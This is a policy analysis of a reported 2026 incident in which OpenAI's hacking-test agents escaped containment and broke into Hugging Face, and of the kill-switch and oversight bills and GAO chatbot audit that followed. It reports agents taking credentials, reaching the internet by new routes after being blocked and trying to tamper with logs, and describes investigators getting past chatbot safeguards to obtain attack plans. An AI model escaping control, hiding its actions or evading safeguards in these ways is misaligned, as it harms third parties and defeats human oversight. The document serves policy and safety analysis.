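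OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, and that they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate to the test's scoring program, because they had read online that it checked how an answer was obtained. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

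The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company told law enforcement and disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible.

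When the victim's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. The attacking agents, by contrast, had been running with reduced safeguards all along.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, according to its technical report. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the download service, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened access and resumed hacking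 tests on 7 July. The next day the agents reached the internet again by a different route.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's network led to the discovery. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

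This is why people disagree about who caught the agents. In its first announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity, which is true of the 19 July alert. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it had identified its agent only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, which is also true. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own test.

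It is less clear what the government knew. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an unnamed source who said OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before the company's announcement. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had reported the matter to federal authorities.

The public learned the details in stages. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used accounts on other services, and that it had never intended to release the more capable model. It published its full technical report on 26 August, alongside the one from METR and Redwood. But OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, the 5 July alert, and the six days after the break-in when OpenAI still hadn't noticed it. Outsiders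 have to rely on OpenAI's own account of its mistakes at those times.

### A bill drafted before the disclosure

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out that the draft they posted is dated 13 July. On that day the agents were still inside Hugging Face, and neither company had announced anything. The incident therefore can't have prompted the bill, though it may have affected when the sponsors introduced it, and it did give them a vivid example.

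The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a more plausible cause, since it came a month before the draft. The sponsors complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models, and promised that the bill would address the problems behind both episodes (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June.

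### What the bill would require

The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has one test for AI systems and another for companies. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use don't count.

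Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a company whose only large model was new, because that model would have earned nothing the year before. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from a company's large models in general. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, could correct this, since the bill requires it to revise both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to:

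- stop a model from running;
- cut off everyone's access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the model down completely.

The agency would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or returning customers to an earlier version. A company could not do any of this to copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

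A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one;
2. unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
3. a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
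4. a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that a covered incident had occurred and order the company to take proportionate measures. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, and CISA would check that it had. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied, and the company could take the case to a federal appeals court.

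Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days.

This process is much clearer than the one Anthropic got in June. Homeland Security would have to identify an incident, keep its order proportionate and report its reasoning to Congress, and the company would know where to appeal. The power would still worry other countries, and the bill would have given a legal basis to talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back on such talk.

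At the end of November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed 12 cosponsors by 19 October, ten Democrats and two Republicans. Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November, which should help him reintroduce it if it lapses.

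### Testing the bill against the incident

Suppose the bill had been law since the start of 2026, with CISA's rules in place.

| Date | What happened | What the bill would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet | Possibly a report to Homeland Security by mid-June |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the hacking test and let it continue | Nothing, because this was a test and OpenAI could already have stopped it |
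| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI took the download service offline, then resumed testing | Nothing, for the same reasons |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents returned to the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI didn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | Nothing, because nobody knew which company to order |
| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI found the activity and stopped the test | At most a report by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI went public |
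| 20 to 29 July | OpenAI shut down the unreleased model and its relatives | Possibly a faster shutdown |

The late May entry is the most interesting because much of the activity took place during training, which isn't obviously "structured testing". Agents that reached the internet against their developer's restrictions might well meet the definition of a loss of control, but the unreleased model would also have to count as a covered system. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. The draft is looser, since it applies the requirement of offering systems to others to the company, and OpenAI would meet it through its commercial products. An internal model that cost enough to develop could therefore be covered.

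Even then, CISA would have had to recognise the significance of the agents' messages from a second-hand report. OpenAI admits that in early July its own incident response leaders still didn't grasp the significance of what the team had seen.

Lawyers could also argue about whether the break-in counted as testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had clearly left once they were on Hugging Face's servers. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say the agents were still working on their assigned test. The answer would affect whether OpenAI had to file a report. Either way, an emergency order would be useless until someone had identified which model to stop.

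The shutdown requirement is most relevant to the last stage of the incident. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July but didn't halt all training and use of the main model until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had identified later. By then, Hugging Face had already removed the intruder. A company can't reliably switch off a model unless it knows where every copy is running, and CISA's rules could require companies to keep track of this.

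The bill fits the Fable 5 case no better. Getting a model to repair code it should have refused to examine isn't a loss of control, and nobody reported any deaths or damage. On the public evidence, Homeland Security would have had no covered incident to base an order on. The bill also doesn't change the Commerce Department's export powers, so Commerce could have sent the same letter. Anthropic was already able to shut Fable 5 down in June, and did so less than five hours after the letter arrived.

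According to OpenAI's technical report, the monitoring the company uses on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it hadn't applied that monitoring to the test. A simpler remedy would be a rule that requires live monitoring of internal tests of hacking ability and requires staff to stop a test when an agent gets out. That rule would have applied on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

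### Klonick's case against the kill switch

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, made the best-known argument that Congress was choosing the wrong remedy. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026), published by Lawfare eight days after OpenAI's announcement, described three reactions to the incident. Enthusiasts marvelled at the models' abilities. People worried about human extinction agreed that the models were that capable, but found this alarming. A third group, including many security specialists, thought OpenAI had simply run a dangerous test badly.

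Klonick sided mostly with the third group. She argued that OpenAI's apology also served as an advertisement, shortly before an expected stock market listing, because it presented a failure of the company's controls as proof of how powerful its products were. OpenAI also enrolled the victim in its programme for trusted users of its hacking tools. Klonick borrowed the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that promotes a company's grandest claims by accepting them. She did not suggest that OpenAI had staged the attack.

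Klonick argued that this framing leads regulators to the wrong remedy. A kill switch is the obvious solution if the problem is a machine too powerful to control, but if the problem is a company that turned off its safeguards and built an insecure sandbox, she said, Congress should require incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. She noted that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover internal testing. She also warned that a poor rule is hard to remove once people have built their compliance around it, and gave website cookie notices as an example.

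The step-by-step comparison supports Klonick on the remedy, but her account of how the hype worked is weaker. The sponsors unveiled the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, not one day after, as she wrote. More importantly, the draft was older than the announcement, so OpenAI's description of the incident can't have shaped it. The description may still have shaped how other members of Congress saw the bill.

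She also wrote a month before the technical report, and her image of an open door is only partly right. OpenAI did ignore warnings and let many agents share one password. But its agents also found previously unknown flaws, and when OpenAI closed their first route to the internet, they found another almost immediately. Better-run tests would have caught the agents sooner but might not have contained them.

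Lieu answered this kind of scepticism by saying that agents were already attacking real companies. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, which his office posted as *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he cited "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to act before January. Supporters also wanted the bill for future cases. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that no law guarantees that a company can shut down a powerful model that escapes human control.

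Safety researchers objected for a different reason to treating the incident as ordinary carelessness. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence. The investigators found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, and a stronger sandbox is only part of the answer if the systems inside it try to hide what they are doing. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticised the company's August report for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. This was nearly the opposite of Klonick's complaint, but both may be fair, since OpenAI's tone changed considerably between July and August.

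Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, took a position between the two. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he called the incident a major security failure that OpenAI had turned into a publicity opportunity, but thought it had real implications well beyond one company. His view seems about right. It supports Klonick's rules for testing now and does not rule out a shutdown power later. However, the July incident is poor evidence for that power, because OpenAI stopped the test soon after it understood what was happening.

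### The price of owning up

OpenAI's disclosures prompted inquiries from members of Congress and state attorneys general. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked on 31 July for a briefing on why OpenAI hadn't detected the attack in real time. Republican state attorneys general told the company on 4 August to preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent questions on 10 August. When the full report came out, his office published a second letter that used the report against the company, listing the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and noting that testing had continued after each. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and accused OpenAI of withholding important details, CyberScoop reported.

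A company watching this could reasonably decide to disclose less, as OpenAI itself once did. After a hacker broke into its systems in 2023, OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, which summarises a July 2024 New York Times report. Executives reasoned that the hacker hadn't taken customer information and seemed to have no link to a foreign government. Legislators couldn't ask about the breach or cite it in support of a bill for more than a year.

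Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in legal work and lost business, and hiding it costs $100 million if the truth comes out. A company that cared only about money would disclose if it thought the chance of exposure was above 10%. In July 2026, exposure was close to certain. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, gone to law enforcement, and found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. OpenAI deserves some credit for going public within a day of making the connection, but it probably couldn't have stayed silent for long.

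The late May activity was much easier to keep quiet because no outsider had noticed it. OpenAI described it publicly only after the July attack had brought in investigators. Regulators would most like to hear about incidents like this, while there is still time to prevent something worse, but these incidents are also the least likely to become public on their own.

Disclosure doesn't always bring regulation. Anthropic revealed in April that Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox and posted on public web pages, and Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists this among several signs of growing autonomy that drew little or no reaction from the press or policymakers. The July incident had an outside victim, which probably explains much of the difference in reaction. In the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures of their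 own, according to LawAI (2026). Disclosure may have felt safer once OpenAI had taken most of the criticism. But the White House's reporting mandate in October followed Anthropic's own reports, so disclosure does carry a risk for companies.

A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because companies that report honestly would no longer face scrutiny that their competitors avoid. The Kill Switch Act would partly address the problem. It would keep companies' submissions out of public records and require officials setting a penalty to consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation. But its exclusion for structured testing would make reporting optional for most laboratory near misses and give companies a reason to classify as much of their work as possible as testing.

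METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need to choose which dates to examine, whereas METR and Redwood had only the week that OpenAI gave them.

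## The federal audit of chatbot safeguards and the bills before Congress, autumn 2026

Congress can check a company's safeguards without waiting for the company to disclose a failure. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tested four popular chatbots without telling the companies that run them. All four helped GAO's investigators plan an attack. GAO released the results on 18 November. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major measures that would let the government block a dangerous model, though none had become law.

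### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and damage the economy. In March, Representative August Pfluger separately asked GAO to review how malicious actors already use AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

Investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they picked the four most-used platforms as of April (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned each to a scenario. They tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

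Every platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours, with a method and specific targets, and three also suggested when to strike. Each platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. One company later discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. It said a third had drawn harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's cybersecurity audits, was unimpressed because his investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

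GAO then checked whether the plans would work by visiting sites and consulting experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. They confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. They also found mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place on a map and an obstacle missing from one plan, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

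The published audit leaves out the prompts and the instructions, and doesn't identify which platform produced which plan. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked for them. It offered concluding observations but no recommendations. GAO mostly reviews government programmes, but this time it tested private products. Hassan concluded that Congress must act. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

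### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google stressed that GAO had used earlier models. According to Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings and disputed the comparison between models.

Google has a point, because safeguards can improve a great deal in seven months. But newer ones aren't always good enough. GPT-5.6 came out after GAO's tests, and UK AISI got past its cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch. Nobody outside the companies can tell from the audit or the companies' letters whether the same attacks would work today. GAO still has its prompts and could find out by running them again, ideally just before Hassan's hearing.

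### What four tests can show

A single success proves that a platform's safeguards can fail, but not how often they do. If every platform had the same 90% chance of providing a plan within 12 hours, four successes in four tests would be quite likely. But they would still happen about 5% of the time if that chance were only 47% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The audit is therefore good evidence that a patient investigator will often succeed, but weak evidence that one always will.

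The audit also provides no basis for ranking the companies, because each platform faced only one of the two scenarios. A platform that looked worse might just have had the easier subject. Anthropic's objection to the comparison seems right, although readers couldn't rank the companies anyway without knowing which platform was which.

An earlier test was better suited to comparisons. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that in late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, working with CNN, ran 18 scenarios on ten chatbots using fake profiles, including some of minors. DeepSeek helped in 96% of exchanges, while Claude refused in 68%, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. That test measured how often a chatbot gave some help, whereas GAO measured whether a persistent adult could assemble a complete plan,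 which is closer to Hassan's concern. A regulator would want both measurements, taken on the same models in the same month.

The larger gap concerns how much the chatbots add to what a user could already do. In GAO's summary, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms turned it into viable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, the time saved could matter a great deal to someone working alone. However, GAO's summary of its method mentions no group that tried the same planning with a search engine, so "weeks or months" looks like a judgement rather than a measurement. The April demonstration for House members also lacked a comparison, but GAO did much better in one respect, because it had experts check the answers.

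The testers' abilities could bias the result in either direction. GAO's investigators knew how to get around safeguards and had specialists to catch errors. An angry amateur might have neither advantage but could visit a site as easily as GAO did. According to ABC News, authorities have said that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, so criminals do ask for this kind of help, whether or not it made their attacks worse.

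GAO also tested only the most popular hosted services. An attacker who knows how to install an open-weight model could avoid the safeguards that GAO defeated by running that model instead.

### How the FRONTIER Act began

The oldest of the three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, began as the core of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June. They and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Two other representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

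*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap between draft and bill at seven weeks, which dates the draft to early June. That is before the break-in at Hugging Face and about a week before the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's announcement, two days before the bills, is therefore unlikely to have prompted both. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April is a more likely cause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift in the debate afterward, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. The suspension may still have given the sponsors a reason to hurry. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another sponsor, had both signed the June letter asking Commerce to justify it.

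California's and New York's laws mostly require a company to report an incident only after someone has been harmed. The June draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" did not require harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company might therefore have had to report a universal jailbreak for biological weapons before anyone used it. However, the definition left out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, which the state laws include.

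The July bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also have allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment. In exchange, the federal rules would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favored the bill.

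That exchange was the most disputed part. DLA Piper had warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as quoted in ArcaMax. Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws would survive.

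### Three ways to block a model

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in when the government gets involved:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a good deal would depend on how the regulator used its power to block.
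- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

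The table shows how the proposals differ by applying their main provisions to the year's failures. It is one interpretation of those provisions, and details of the final texts could change it.

| Failure in 2026 | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO gets past four chatbots' safeguards | A block, if the regulator judged a model dangerous | Testing before approval might have found the weakness | Resident evaluators might have found it, but the liability rule probably wouldn't apply |
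| Amazon's researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards | The regulator could test the finding, then block or not | Approval would already have been given, so the question is whether to withdraw it | Evaluators could have tried the technique on the spot |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | A block, but only once officials knew | Little, because one of the models was never meant for release | Evaluators might have seen the early alerts, and OpenAI could owe damages |

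Approval before release is the strictest of these ideas for public products, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because the agents came from an internal test. A government evaluator inside OpenAI, with no launch schedule to protect, might have asked the company to stop the hacking test after the early warnings. But the evaluator might also have missed the significance of those warnings, as OpenAI's own responders did.

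The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft also fits the Hugging Face case well, but it fits GAO's test badly. When a chatbot helps a user plan a bombing, the model has done what the user asked, and the harm comes from the user. A court might stretch "unintended actions" to cover this, since the developer didn't intend it, but a victim's lawyer would find that hard to argue. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting in June on an earlier blueprint for frontier AI, called liability the hardest part to define, because a one-line principle leaves the standard of care undecided.

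Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, more than two years after GAO ran its tests.

For a company, the biggest change might be procedural. Commerce already blocked a model in June, using an export law and a letter that did not explain why. In an August letter, a group of senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A statute could require evidence, notice and a right of appeal, which is roughly what Anthropic asked for at the time. It would also give Commerce a much clearer power to block models.

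### What a regulator could ask of a safeguard

A rule that let officials block any model with a known jailbreak would apply to every model. "Dangerous" therefore needs a narrower definition, and the effects of the three proposals will depend heavily on how the regulator defines it.

One option is for the regulator to choose a few severe harms and require safeguards against them to withstand expert attack for a set time. Suppose the standard is that a skilled team needs at least 200 hours, on average, to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, the chance of finding none in T hours at a 200-hour average is e^(−T/200). Testers would have to fail for about 600 hours before they could be 95% confident that the model met the standard, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

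By the same arithmetic, the 1,700 hours of unsuccessful attempts on Anthropic's improved classifiers support a claim of about 570 hours. UK AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would fall far short of a 200-hour standard, though that test concerned hacking, for which a regulator might set a different figure.

The weak point is the assumption that every hour of testing is equivalent, because attackers keep inventing new methods. UK AISI developed a stronger one a month after Anthropic published its figure of 1,700 hours. A pass would have to expire, perhaps after a few months or whenever someone publishes a new kind of attack. The regulator would also need to consider capability gain, since a six-hour jailbreak hardly matters if the model can't provide dangerous information. It would have to limit how many harmless requests a company may block, or a developer could pass by refusing many ordinary chemistry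 questions.

A regulator could also test safeguards against a whole series of related requests. If about two thirds of GAO's 300 prompts drew refusals or redirections, the safeguards look respectable when scored one request at a time, but GAO still obtained the plan. The regulator would check how soon the developer notices someone who has triggered dozens of refusals on the same subject, and what the developer does next.

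This would also rely less on guessing a user's motives, which Walsh thinks the technology currently can't do, according to FedScoop. Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, makes a similar point in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), arguing that the safeguard depends on a signal the attacker writes. Lying about a motive is easier than hiding a long run of refusals, although an attacker can spread the refusals across several accounts.

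### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had passed, other states might have been unable to pass similar laws.

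An annual audit is a poor way to measure resistance to jailbreaks, because that resistance can change within weeks. It is better suited to checking things that change more slowly, such as whether a company runs the monitoring it promised and what its staff do with alerts. An auditor who went through OpenAI's records for May to July 2026 would have found the missed warnings. Unlike METR and Redwood Research, the auditor could also have chosen which dates to examine.

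Opinions differ on who should do the auditing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a statement on the FRONTIER Act posted by Capitol Releases. The Institute for Security and Technology thought government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also warned that a testing requirement works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep up with each release. Auditors chosen and paid by the developer would have a reason to be lenient. Government assessors would avoid that problem, but those in the Commerce Department would work for an agency that also promotes American industry.

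### When employees talk to evaluators

The government learned of most of the failures in 2026 from companies, testers or victims, though employees often know earlier. In October, a dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain employees' position is.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety inside the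 company. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts are plausible. An evaluator needs staff to speak to it frankly, but a company can't let every employee decide which secrets to share, particularly when they might include working attacks. Who is right depends on what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI had authorised, which the two sides' statements don't establish.

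The law would probably not have helped the researchers much even if their account is entirely correct. California's SB 53 protects safety staff only when they take a serious concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and METR is none of these. The researchers might have a claim if they could show that OpenAI punished them for warning managers, but OpenAI denies that motive. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

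The June draft of the Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections taken from another bipartisan measure, according to DLA Piper. Such protections usually cover reports to government. Congress could extend them to staff who talk to named outside evaluators, such as METR, that have agreed to keep the information confidential. Leaks to competitors would not be protected.

The SAFE AI draft might unintentionally have a similar effect. If government evaluators worked inside the company, an employee worried about a test could tell one of them in person, and would have a good argument that this counted as telling a federal authority under California's law. The concern would still have to be serious enough to qualify, and much of what safety researchers discuss with evaluators, such as doubts about a test's design, is routine and falls well short of a catastrophe.

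### Objections to the bills

Companies object mainly to delay. A developer that waits weeks for approval falls behind competitors that don't, including Chinese ones, and the administration has used the same argument to keep its own framework voluntary. The senators who wrote in August countered that unpredictable controls already give businesses a reason to adopt open-weight models from China, because nobody can withdraw those overnight. Published criteria and a fixed deadline for decisions would answer some of the industry's complaint, but an understaffed regulator could still cause delays if it couldn't finish its tests on time. Companies have also come to accept some regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, which is much milder than requiring approval.

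Another objection to requiring approval concerns civil liberties. People use chatbots to read, write and argue, so a government that can block a model's release can influence what they read. An official might call a model dangerous because of its politics. In its lawsuit over the Fable 5 suspension, Legion LegalTech made the related argument that the law protects the free exchange of informational materials. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for blocking a release to a short list of physical and cyber harms, and by giving the company a quick route to court.

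Privacy is harder to protect. A developer can notice a campaign like GAO's only by watching what its users ask over days or weeks, and most people who ask about bombs are students, novelists or worried parents. A legal duty would make companies monitor conversations for misuse more than they already do, and they would probably report people to the police when in doubt. Limits on how long companies keep flagged conversations and when they may share them would help, but catching persistent attackers would still conflict with leaving everyone else alone.

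No open-weight model could meet a 200-hour standard, or even a one-hour standard, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Applied literally, such a rule would ban open-weight releases of capable models. A fairer test would measure what an open model can do without its safeguards. Developers could then freely publish models below a set level of danger, and would need a decision from the regulator only for those above it. American researchers and small companies would still lose the use of any models the regulator blocked, while a developer in Beijing could publish an equally capable one that Americans could download the same day.
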